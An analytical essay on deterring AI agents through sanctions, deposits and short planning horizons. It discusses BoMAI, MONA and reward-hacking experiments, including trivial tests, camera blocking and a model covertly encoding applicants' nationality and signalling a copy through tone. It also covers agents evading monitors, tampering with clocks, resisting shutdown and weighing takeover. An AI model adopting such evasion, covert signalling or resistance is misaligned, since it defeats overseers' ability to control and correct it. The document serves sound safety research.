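How much a short-sighted agent loses from ending a task early depends on when it would have received the reward. If the reward comes only on completion, an agent with γ = 0.9 has almost nothing to lose when it is 100 steps from finishing, but nearly the whole reward to lose when it is one step away. The classifier acts immediately in both cases, but the sanction delay lasts until the agent would have received the reward.

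Withdrawn permissions avoid much of this problem, provided the agent is using them. Suppose a tool brings an agent a benefit of $w$ at every step. Losing the tool for good, starting now, costs it

$$w + \gamma w + \gamma^2 w + \dots = \frac{w}{1-\gamma}$$

which is ten steps' benefit at γ = 0.9. A suspension of 29 steps already carries 95% of that weight. Long bans therefore add almost nothing to the deterrence of short-sighted agents, and an enforcer can use brief suspensions that do little damage when they turn out to be mistaken. The drawback is a limit on what suspension can deter. With an even chance of detection, this agent will still take any gain worth more than five steps' use of the tool.

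For learning agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest look-back windows, in which a penalty covers the recent steps that contributed to collusion as well as the current one. During training, this can remove the delay altogether because the designer can subtract the penalty from the reward recorded at the offending step. After deployment, a look-back rule increases the threatened loss, but the agent still doesn't incur it until detection. Training penalties can also teach a model to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the misdeed. When Anthropic put a similar classifier into its training environments, it modified the program to avoid encouraging evasion.

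An enforcer could also fine an agent as soon as suspicion arises and refund the money if a review clears it. Beccaria accepted a similar measure, imprisonment before trial, only for as long as the trial took to prepare and only as strictly as needed to keep the accused from fleeing or hiding evidence.

A refund does little for a short-sighted agent. If the review takes 30 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 values the refund of a 100-point charge at about 4, so even a wrongly accused agent counts the charge as a loss of about 96. Fully compensating it would take a refund of about 2,360. The charge can still deter misconduct, but only because agents that misbehave are suspected more often. If half of offenders and a tenth of compliant agents are suspected, misconduct raises the expected loss by about 40. The refund mainly protects the agent's owner, who can easily wait 30 steps.

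### Why a deposit does not remove the delay

A deposit seems to solve the problem. The agent hands over money before it starts work, so the enforcer can keep the money as soon as a misdeed comes to light.

An agent that has posted a deposit has already parted with the money. Misconduct costs it only the return of the deposit at the end of the job, which it discounts like anything else in the future. If a deposit of 1,000 is due back in 100 steps, an agent with γ = 0.9 values it at about 0.03, even if misconduct would forfeit it immediately. A deposit guarantees that the enforcer can collect, which is valuable with agents that could spend or hide their funds, but it doesn't shorten the delay. The same applies to an agent with hyperbolic preferences that agrees to a bond well in advance. When it is tempted, the bond deters it only as much as it values the later return at that point.

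Paying the deposit back gradually works much better. If the agent receives 10 at every step for 100 steps and forfeits the rest when the enforcer detects a misdeed, it has about 90 to lose at the start instead of 0.03. This protection fades as the balance runs down. With five payments left the agent stands to lose about 37, and after the last payment it has nothing to lose. The enforcer would have to top up the balance from what the agent earns, or keep the final payments large. The enforcer could also take the deposit in something the agent uses as it works, such as computing power, so that seizing it slows the agent down immediately.

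### Speed against accuracy

Evidence takes time to gather. Suppose an immediate check catches 20% of misdeeds, while an audit 30 steps later catches 90%. The sanction is the same in both cases. The immediate check gives the agent more to fear when

$$0.2 > 0.9\,\gamma^{30}$$

that is, when γ is below about 0.951, or an effective horizon of about 20 steps. The next table gives the smallest sanction that deters, as a multiple of the gain. Its last column assumes that the audit catches 90% of the misdeeds that the check misses.

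| γ | Immediate check alone | Audit after 30 steps alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 26.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.951 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

An enforcer that doesn't know how patient its agents are should probably run both the check and the audit if it has the resources. The check limits how bad the result can be if the agents are short-sighted, and the audit takes few resources to deter patient ones.

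The immediate check looks worse once it also punishes the innocent. An agent that expects to suffer some sanctions however it behaves has less reason to behave well. If a check flags compliant actions at a rate $f$, the condition for deterrence becomes

$$(p-f)L \ge g$$

With $p$ at 20% and $f$ at 5%, the sanction must be 6.7 times the gain instead of 5. At $f$ = 15% it must be 20 times the gain, and at $f$ = 20% no sanction works. If the audit wrongly blames 1% of compliant agents and the check wrongly blames 5%, the check does better when the agent's patience is below 0.942, instead of below 0.951.

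When misdeeds are rare, these rates can also produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If one action in a thousand is a misdeed, the check catches 20 of the 100 misdeeds in 100,000 actions and flags about 5,000 innocent actions. Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctioning every kind of coordination too harshly makes agents overly cautious, so that they give up legitimate cooperation as well. Mistaken shutdowns are worse, because they give compliant agents a reason to resist their overseers. Immediate sanctions should therefore be mild and easy to reverse, with permanent measures left for a slower review.

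An agent's record can make a quick check more accurate without adding delay. If one in ten of an agent's past actions was a misdeed, nearly a third of the alarms it sets off will be genuine, compared with one in 250 in the example above. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* gives some experimental support for using records this way. In simulations with language-model agents, misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement rules to get ahead of their competitors, although nobody had trained or prompted them to. Rules that estimated each agent's reliability over time and raised the penalty for repeated misbehaviour resisted this exploitation across three environments, at a similar or lower cost than the alternatives. If the agent is short-sighted, the reliability estimate still helps the enforcer judge the present case, but the agent discounts the heavier penalty because it lies in the future.

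Deferred pay involves the same trade-off. In a model by Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp, employers learn more about an employee's work the longer they wait before paying a bonus, but an impatient employee values a late bonus less. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra information outweighs the loss from the employee's impatience.

The same reasoning implies that the best time for a sanction is often after a moderate delay. Suppose the chance of catching a misdeed starts at 20% and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 90% with every step of waiting. For an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the threat is strongest after 8 steps, when the chance of detection has reached 60%. After discounting, the expected penalty is 40% of the full sanction, twice that of an immediate check. The best delay is 4 steps at γ = 0.9 and 21 steps at γ = 0.99. The case for speed therefore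 supports shortening investigations to fit the agent, but it supports instant punishment only where waiting reveals little.

Some misdeeds cannot be sanctioned without some delay, however large the enforcement budget. Proving collusion between firms takes evidence from several rounds, because no single price or output is enough. When several agents acted together, investigators may also need time to work out which was responsible. Human review adds further delay. Anthropic has described such a backlog in its training, where automated tools flagged faulty environments but a person had to rule on each one. By spring 2026, faults were appearing faster than the company could fix or remove them.

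### Prompt rewards

Discounting shrinks promised rewards just as it shrinks threatened losses. Some safety researchers want to make deals with AI systems that may be misaligned. For example, a developer could pay a model to point out where its earlier copies secretly sabotaged safety research.

In a long-term deal, the model behaves well now in return for resources years later. It has to value a distant reward and trust that people will deliver the resources even though the staff, the company's owners or the law may have changed by then. Trust matters more here than with threats, because people have to follow through on a promise that works but not on a threat that works.

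A deal that both sides complete within hours or days avoids most of this. The model trades evidence that people can check immediately for something it can use immediately. Such rewards also suit short-sighted agents. Resources that bring lasting influence appeal mainly to ambitious systems and are more dangerous to give them.

Quick deals work only for things people can verify quickly. Evidence of past misconduct qualifies, but a promise never to attempt a takeover does not, because nobody can confirm it when the reward is given. Once a model has its reward, it has no further reason to keep the promise. Regular small rewards for continued good conduct would extend the arrangement. However, if a harmless request takes almost no effort to satisfy, a developer perhaps has a moral duty to grant it unconditionally, and could then no longer offer it as a reward.

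### Harms that come to light late

Nobody can sanction an AI agent for a misdeed before discovering it, and the worst misdeeds may stay hidden longest. A flaw planted in software might surface years later. After a successful takeover, nobody could punish the agent.

Supporters of fast sanctions can answer the point about takeover without relying on punishment afterwards. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the prize in the 200-step example at less than a millionth of what it would lose by making the attempt, so it has no reason to start. If it took some of the early steps anyway, perhaps because they helped with its current task, each would be a minor offence that overseers could punish at once. Beccaria recommended something similar for people. He argued that they tend to see the punishment for a great crime as remote and improbable, so punishing small crimes publicly makes more of an impression.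 People deterred from small crimes would then not go on to great ones.

For harms such as the hidden flaw, enforcers can punish the conduct that creates the risk before any damage occurs, as police do when they fine a speeding driver who has hit nobody. An agent that writes software could face an immediate sanction for skipping a required test or leaving a gap in its logs. Enforcers could also immediately and thoroughly inspect a random 5% of its work. If those inspections reliably exposed misconduct, a sanction of 20 times the gain would deter even an agent with no concern for the future. The agent's owner can still be held liable for damage that appears later. Owners usually plan much further ahead than their agents, so this liability gives them a reason to pay for early checks.

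These answers don't cover misdeeds that pay off at once, break no rule that a monitor can check, and pass for good work even under close inspection. A sanction that depends on the eventual damage comes too late to deter a short-sighted agent, and making it heavier helps only up to the limit of what the agent has to lose. The agent doesn't need to hide such a misdeed for long. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, even a guaranteed sanction of five times the gain fails to deter if it comes 16 steps later.

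## The case for limiting how far ahead an agent looks

The other design leaves sanctions as they are and limits how far ahead the agent plans. Most researchers who have proposed such limits wanted to prevent deception and tampering, and wrote little or nothing about sanctions.

### A utility function that ends on a set date

The simplest proposal concerns an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. Its utility function, the formula that scores outcomes for it, would drop to zero on a set date and stay there. This is a hard horizon with a fixed deadline. Deceiving people on a large scale takes time, because the oracle has to work out a plan and then give up some utility carrying it out before it gets the benefit. If the date falls before the benefit, the oracle loses utility by deceiving people and gains none, however large the benefit would have been.

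An oracle with a short horizon may also help people watch systems with longer horizons. If it has thought of a deceptive plan that would take too long to benefit it, it loses nothing by describing the plan to people, and might do so for a small immediate reward.

The system also needs a way to tell the date. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) warns that an AI might find ways to stop and start its internal clock. An agent that froze the clock one step before the deadline would have unlimited time, so it would have a reason to seek control of the clock. Dedicated hardware could measure time by radioactive decay, which no agent can slow down. But the agent might interfere with the signal between that hardware and the software that reads it.

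*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a short-time-horizon agent that acts indefinitely. It plans every action using a deliberately inaccurate model in which the world stops after $N$ steps. The agent never invests in new capabilities whose benefits arrive only after more than $N$ steps, and it has no deadline to postpone. Like any agent with a rolling horizon, though, it may pursue a distant reward once ordinary work has brought that reward within $N$ steps.

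### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an algorithm whose planning horizon ends before the door to its room opens. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps, and BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode only. If the operator presses a button to leave early, the episode ends before the door opens, with a reward of zero for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

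BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. If it persuaded the operator to take over a data centre on its behalf, it would receive the last reward it was trying to increase before the operator got there, so the takeover would gain it nothing. It might still seek influence inside the room, such as over the operator's opinion of its work.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent in this position "properly unambitious", meaning that it in fact gains nothing by intervening in the outside world. But an agent acts on what it believes, and BoMAI has to learn how its world works. It compares many world-models, each an account of how actions lead to observations and rewards, and plans with the most probable one.

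Two of these models could fit all of BoMAI's experience but define the reward differently, one as the number the operator types and the other as the number stored in the computer's memory. They make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If BoMAI relied on the second model, it could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changed the stored number. It would then have a goal in the outside world even though the room was perfectly sealed.

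The remedy is to penalize memory use, because a model that tracks the outside world during an episode must store more information than one that tracks only the room. BoMAI initially gives each model a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the memory the model uses during an episode and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0.9$, a model that needs 100 extra cells of memory starts with about 0.00003 of the weight it would otherwise have. Models can update their representation of the outside world between episodes without penalty.

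Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that the true account of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. It also assumes that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside interventions affect rewards needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, those that handled larger environments used more memory. This pattern fits the general idea but doesn't test the case of the altered memory cell.

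BoMAI also learns to collect at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in occasional practice episodes that become rarer over time. No real computer could run it, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Its safety guarantee also holds only in the long run. For the early episodes, there is an informal argument that BoMAI would soon learn that rewards stop when the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make dangerous plans there.

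An agent that is indifferent to the outside world can still threaten it. BoMAI might tell the operator that a disaster will follow unless it gets high rewards, and it would have no reason to call the disaster off once it had received them. Cohen and colleagues answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent the disaster by doing nothing after leaving the room. That is less reassuring if the operator can't tell which ordinary actions would cause it.

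### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

An agent that has to send emails or run software on other people's machines can't work in a sealed room. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) leave the agent in contact with its environment but shorten the horizon over which its training optimises. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses a strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward for something its designers didn't want.

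Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the discounted rewards that come later. MONA credits it only with

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^{I} + r^{A}$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task. The agent in effect has a discount factor of 0. Only the overseer plans for the future, so training gives the agent no reason to adopt a plan whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate result of its action and the approval for it. A MONA agent may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

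They compared the two methods in three settings. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the model under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the input unchanged. The MONA model earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

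The second setting was a loan decision. The model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Ordinary training produced a higher score because the model had learned to describe the finances of English applicants more negatively than those of Welsh applicants. The monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

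The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect two rewards. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from the original project's published data:

| Training | Blocks the camera | Behaves as intended |
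|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from Heath's pilot, which replaced ideal approval with a trained classifier. The agent didn't cheat, but it usually failed at the task. Heath attributes the failures to too little training, since the pilot ran for 1,536 steps and the original ran for about a million. The pilot doesn't show whether a realistic overseer can give a short-sighted agent enough guidance to be useful.

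MONA also worked on an agent that already cheated. Farquhar and colleagues started one run from a policy that always blocked the camera, and training removed that behavior. MONA had therefore changed which behavior was rewarded, rather than only keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

Limiting how far ahead an agent looks also makes it miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to play such a move, since no overseer would have approved it. In theory the loss in performance can be small. Perfect approval leads to an optimal agent, and approval based on how well an expert would do from each position leads to an agent at least as good as the expert. The team still advised against using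 MONA on the systems of 2025, because developers could probably notice and correct reward hacking in those systems before it did serious harm.

### DeepMind's assessment

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the wider safety strategy of Google DeepMind, where the MONA team worked, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They class a limited planning horizon as a safer design pattern, meaning a choice that helps but is not sufficient on its own. They value it because it can prevent an agent from exploiting its reward even when nobody can detect the bad behaviour during training.

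Shah and colleagues are less hopeful about agents that optimise less hard in general, such as those that take the first option above some threshold. This weakens all of an agent's planning, while myopic training leaves its performance on short tasks intact. A simple version of myopic training might still produce agents that can't plan for the long term, which would rule out many uses. They see an overseer's approval as the likely remedy, partly because the overseer doesn't have to be as inventive as the agent. For example, a programmer can often recognise that a test covers an important case they hadn't thought of.

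They list myopic training with approval as the only method in their limited optimisation category that anyone has tried on frontier AI systems, and they ask for more research on how much it reduces performance. Several of them also worked on MONA, so their support is informed but not independent.

### How much work needs a long horizon

How much a horizon limit reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how much useful work needs long-term goals. Some computer scientists argue that very little does. A bridge design or a piece of software can be extremely hard to produce, but people can judge it on its merits when it is finished. Only jobs such as running a company or a country call for strategies that nobody can assess until years later.

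The argument is that extra intelligence brings less of an advantage in those jobs. Complex weather models are much better than simple rules at forecasting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. The same may be true in business and politics. Scores from Swedish army entrance tests seem consistent with this, since they suggest that leading a company or a country demands less of this kind of ability than engineering, law or medicine.

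If that is right, a long-horizon AI system would have to compete with people helped by short-horizon systems, and it might have no great advantage. Short-horizon systems could also check the long-horizon ones. They could monitor other systems, find weaknesses in networks before an attacker does, and help prove that important software is secure. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so the checker could be the weaker system.

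Critics reply that the test scores are weak evidence because companies choose leaders for many qualities at once. This lowers leaders' average on any one quality, and a machine could be strong in all of them. A dangerous system also may not need a long-term strategy. If it could break into enough computers within a few days, the takeover delay would be short, and a horizon limit would have to be even shorter.

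*Scheming AIs* (2023) takes a middle position. It accepts that short-horizon systems can sometimes do superhuman work on long-term projects, and that this looks quite a bit safer than building a system with a long-term goal. But it also cautions that developers may not have enough control over a system's goals to keep them short-term, that somebody could fairly easily turn a short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term optimiser, and that training a system directly on long tasks might work better. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is somewhat encouraging about control. It suggests that short-sightedness is a coarse property and may be easier to produce and check than most other features of a goal.

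### What a short horizon does to a threat

A fully myopic agent, with a discount factor of γ = 0, ignores every later sanction, however large. BoMAI looks further ahead, but only to the end of its current episode, when the door to its sealed room opens. A threat to switch it off after that has no effect on its behavior during the episode.

Approval could fill this gap. Farquhar and colleagues don't discuss sanctions, so what follows is an inference from their formula. An overseer who foresees that an action will bring a sanction can subtract the expected loss from the approval for that action. If the overseer puts the chance of the sanction at $\hat{p}$, a misdeed that gains $g$ stops paying when

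$$\hat{p}L \ge g$$

The agent incurs the charge when it acts, so the condition no longer depends on the delay, and the same condition holds even for an agent with γ = 0.

The agent no longer has to foresee the sanction, but the overseer does. As with false alarms from an immediate check, what counts is the difference between the chance of a sanction that the overseer assigns to the misdeed and the chance assigned to the honest alternative. For a gain of 100:

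| Overseer's estimate for the misdeed | Estimate for the honest action | Smallest sanction that works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 200 |
| 50% | 10% | 250 |
| 30% | 5% | 400 |
| 12% | 10% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 10% | none |

The last row covers a software flaw that looks like good work even under close inspection. Neither advance charges nor fast sanctions can address it.

What the overseer predicts also matters. Suppose an agent earns money by sending out malicious software, which a scanner catches unless the agent compresses it. If the overseer based the sanction on the chance of getting caught, it would penalize the compressed version less and teach the agent to hide. Applying the full sanction for the misdeed itself avoids this. The same danger arises if the overseer hands the forecast to a better predictor. Farquhar and colleagues consider a prediction market on the loan task, where traders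 might notice the hidden signal of nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then unknowingly approve the cheating.

The protection would be lost if the developer waited to see which actions led to sanctions and penalized only those, much like the look-back windows that Idowu and colleagues suggest, even though hindsight may seem more reliable than a forecast. If the penalty depends on whether anyone later discovers the misdeed, the agent gains immediately from anything that makes discovery less likely, including tampering with the investigation. Something similar happened on the loan task when the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made. The model under training learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary, and the reward hacking returned.

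This penalty is applied during training rather than threatened, so announcing a new one after training would not influence the agent. An overseer who stayed on after training could respond to a forecast of harm by immediately withdrawing a tool. But that sanction would be based on a prediction instead of evidence, and it would punish some agents for harm that never happens. These arguments also assume that short-sighted training produces a short-sighted agent, which experiments would have to test separately.

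### Setting the horizon just past the sanction

Placing the horizon just past the sanction is a bad choice for an agent whose utility function ends on a set date. Suppose a sanction takes ten steps to arrive and a takeover takes 200. If the deadline is step 11, a sanction can deter misdeeds only at the first step. If the deadline is step 20, a sanction can deter them in half of the agent's steps, and if it is step 190, in about 95%. The deadline should therefore come as late as the takeover delay safely allows. In the last ten steps, when a sanction would arrive too late to deter misdeeds, the agent should do only work in which it can do little harm.

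The agent that always plans $N$ steps ahead fits the idea best. If $N$ is 10 or slightly more, every sanction falls within its planning horizon, whenever the misdeed occurs. Developers could set $N$ high enough to allow for slow investigations and still keep it far below 200.

BoMAI is limited by the closed door of its room rather than by the number of steps, so a very long episode would in principle be no more dangerous than a short one, provided that nothing inside the room could affect the world outside. The operator can punish misconduct by ending the episode. If BoMAI earns 0.8 per step in a 100-step episode, it loses 48 if the episode ends after step 40, but only 4 if it ends after step 95. Holding back most of the reward until a review at the end would help. Since the reward for each step is capped at 1, a ten-step review puts at most 10 at stake, so the operator would have to give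 very little reward during the work itself.

The review must rely on evidence available in the room. If the operator kept the episode open while colleagues tested BoMAI's advice outside the room, the result would affect the episode's reward. BoMAI would then have a reason to influence the outside world, and the set-up would no longer make it properly unambitious. A sanction that depends on what happens outside must therefore fall beyond BoMAI's horizon.

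MONA has an adjustable version, in which training counts the rewards of the next $M$ steps in full and leaves everything later to the overseer's approval. For training to count a sanction ten steps away, $M$ would have to be at least 10. But the limit on $M$ is the length of the shortest reward hack that nobody detects. That could be much shorter than a takeover delay, since the trick with the trivial tests took only two steps.

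In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons made cheating more common. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the grid so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, it began to cheat only at longer horizons. Developers won't usually know how many steps the easiest hack takes, and even a short horizon doesn't rule out hacking, because an agent may stumble on the first half of a long hack and then need only a few more steps to finish it. If sanctions take longer than the easiest hack, it is safer to keep the horizon $M$ at a single step and have the overseer deduct the sanction from the agent's reward in advance.

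## The case that patient agents are safer and threats add little

Both designs treat an agent's concern for the distant future as dangerous. Some scholars think this concern makes agents safer, and some doubt that threats can restrain a powerful AI system at all. The proposals for short horizons do not address these arguments, so the replies given here are inferred from their reasoning.

### Why a patient AI might take less

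In Thompson's zinc example, humans could still punish theft, and would do so whenever punishing it left them better off than tolerating it. Patience made no difference, because the model had no delay between theft and punishment. Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish and that people can't escape.

Such an AI can take everything people have produced, which brings it $S$ in the first round. People then see little point in producing, so it gets only $s$ in each later round. Or it can take a smaller amount $T$ every round, as a tax light enough that people keep working. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if

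$$\frac{T}{1-\gamma} \ge S + \frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\gamma$ and collecting the terms in γ gives

$$\gamma \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

Thompson gives no numbers for the discount factor (δ in the paper, γ here) or the payoffs, so these are illustrative. If stealing brings in 100 in the first round and 10 in each later round, while taxing brings in 30 every round, the AI taxes when γ is at least about 0.78. The discounted total is 300 for taxing and 190 for stealing at γ = 0.9, compared with 100 and 123 at γ = 0.7.

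| Case | $S$ | $T$ | $s$ | Least γ at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 30 | 10 | 0.78 |
| People keep working under a heavy tax | 100 | 60 | 10 | 0.44 |
| People keep working only under a light tax | 100 | 15 | 10 | 0.94 |
| People go on producing after a theft | 100 | 30 | 25 | 0.93 |

Thompson expects a superintelligent system to be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and can survive through backups. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule to encourage people to produce more.

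The tax is still theft, because the AI gives nothing in return. However patient it is, the AI will not pay for what it takes, since taxing brings in more than honest trade in every round. Its restraint is also most reliable where people will tolerate the heaviest tax. Thompson accepts that the model fits slavery too, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised output. On this account, patience protects people's ability to work, but it protects their freedom only when that suits the AI.

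The argument also requires the AI to keep needing human output. Suppose it could invest its tax revenue of 30 a round for ten rounds in machines that then bring in 40 a round without any people. It would do so if $40\gamma^{10} > 30$, or γ is above about 0.97. An AI with a γ between 0.78 and 0.97 would tax people, and a more patient one would replace them. Thompson answers that even an AI that is better at everything may leave some work to humans, because its own computing power has more valuable uses. That is plausible for some kinds of work, but nobody knows how long it would last.

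### Three conditions for the worst outcome

Thompson describes two further protections. If several AI systems control different territories, people can move their production to a territory whose AI takes less. A patient AI then takes only a little, to keep people from leaving.

The other protection works even if the AI deals with people only once. People can produce just enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI accepts if the goods, discounted for the wait, are worth at least as much to it as its best alternative. If they are worth 50 on delivery and the alternative is worth 30 now, it needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 over the delivery period. This version suits a short-horizon agent best, since it has to look ahead only as far as the delivery. But the model assumes the AI can't force people to work.

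Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when humans can't impose credible sanctions, humans have no exit, and the AI is myopic. A developer who deliberately gives an AI a short horizon therefore creates one of these three conditions.

In the model, however, an impatient AI takes everything in the first round even when people can leave, and treats them more mildly only afterwards. Being able to leave protects people from repeated confiscation, but not from a first confiscation that kills them.

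Supporters of short horizons can also point out that if the AI had to work towards becoming too strong to punish, a short-sighted agent would have had no reason to start. Thompson's argument relies on far more patience than the earlier example, in which a takeover became worthwhile at an effective horizon of 29 decisions. If a round of human production lasts a year, Thompson's threshold of 0.78 corresponds to an effective horizon of about 2.1 million decisions for an agent that makes one a minute. Thompson's AI has also already won, whereas the AI in Saklakov's model still has overseers to remove, and there patience favours confrontation.

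This reply fails if an AI gains such power without seeking it, perhaps because people gradually hand it control of the systems they depend on. In that case, a short horizon would be the wrong trait for the AI to have.

### An AI that already expects to be shut down

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that threats may fail even when humans are strong enough to carry them out. They consider a misaligned AI of roughly human ability, which could do serious harm but might lose a fight with humans.

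In their model, humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if both held back.

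Humans have a reason to attack the AI because the company that built it also owns it. The company would rather run a system whose goals overlap with its own by 80% than one whose goals overlap by 40%, and the law lets it delete the worse one. A misaligned AI therefore expects people to shut it down however it behaves. Threatening to punish it adds no marginal deterrence (the extra restraint from an extra penalty), just as further penalties give someone who already faces execution no reason to stop at one crime.

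Taken literally, this requires shutdown to be certain even for a well-behaved agent. Suppose continued operation is worth ten times what an agent would gain from a misdeed, and overseers catch half of all misdeeds and shut down the agents responsible. The threat still deters the agent as long as it would have at least a 20% chance of surviving if it behaved well.

The timing of the expected shutdown also matters. Suppose two agents each gain 1 from every step of operation, and a newer model will replace them in 1,000 steps. An agent with γ = 0.9 loses 10 if it is shut down immediately, which is almost everything it cares about, and gains almost nothing by escaping replacement. An agent with γ = 0.9999 loses about 952 if it is shut down immediately, but gains about 9,048 by escaping replacement. The patient agent has more to lose from a sanction, and far more to gain by resisting its overseers.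 Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore strongest against threats aimed at patient agents. Supporters of short horizons can accept it and still claim that threats work on short-horizon agents.

### Giving the AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems a stake in peace through the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. They reject a simpler right not to be switched off, because it takes from humans whatever it gives to the AI. The simpler right can work with the original numbers. Humans could leave the AI with 1,500 for obeying, more than the 1,000 it gets from a fight, and keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have no reason to make the bargain, because they would have to give up at least 1,000 and would keep less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone.

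Contracts benefit both sides. In the model, each party earns 3 from every completed trade, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a one-sided attack.

This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this in a footnote, which suggests that discounting would generally just mean more trades before peace pays better. For many agents, however, no number of trades would be enough. An endless series of trades is worth

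$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}$$

which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. An agent with γ = 0.9995 needs 3,583 trades instead of 1,667. For an agent with γ = 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, so it attacks if it can. The payoffs are only illustrative, and growing gains from trade would help a lot. If the gain rose by 0.1% with each trade, the same agent would value the series at about 3 million. But a richer world is also a bigger prize for an attacker.

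The trading must also have no known end. In the last round, an AI would gain 3 by trading and 5,000 by attacking, and humans who foresee this have a reason to attack first. An agent whose utility function ends on a set date has the same problem, unless the gains from an attack would come only after that date.

So the proposal relies on very patient agents, although Salib and Goldstein don't discuss patience as a requirement. They object to threatening an AI that has nothing to lose, but they don't reject sanctions altogether. Once an AI has money, contracts and customers, a court can fine it or bar it from a market, and can make the penalty fit the offence. They want such penalties to enforce the duties that go with an AI's rights, such as not buying weapons and not improving its own abilities without human oversight.

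They concede that an AI with these rights might use its wealth to become powerful enough to attack people without risk to itself. They consider this less likely than a conflict in which AIs have no rights, partly because people may remain useful trading partners for a long time. A supporter of short horizons would see such an attack as the main danger. Saving up for a later takeover makes sense only for an agent that looks far ahead, and short-sighted agents could still make quick deals.

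### How a short horizon can make an agent reckless

An agent with little to lose may also behave badly without any plan to seize power. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose budget rises with its rewards and falls with its losses. The agent stops when the budget reaches zero, so it never bears a loss larger than what it has left.

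Their running example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's remaining goodwill. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one. With a budget of 10 and one exchange left, it compares them as follows:

| Response | Possible results | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
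| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant gives the extreme answer because its loss is capped at 10, however much the user loses. Making the worst result a million times worse would not change its answer. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that penalties can't reliably prevent such gambles, and that a designer should reward a safe alternative instead. In this case, the reward for asking for more detail would have to exceed 9.

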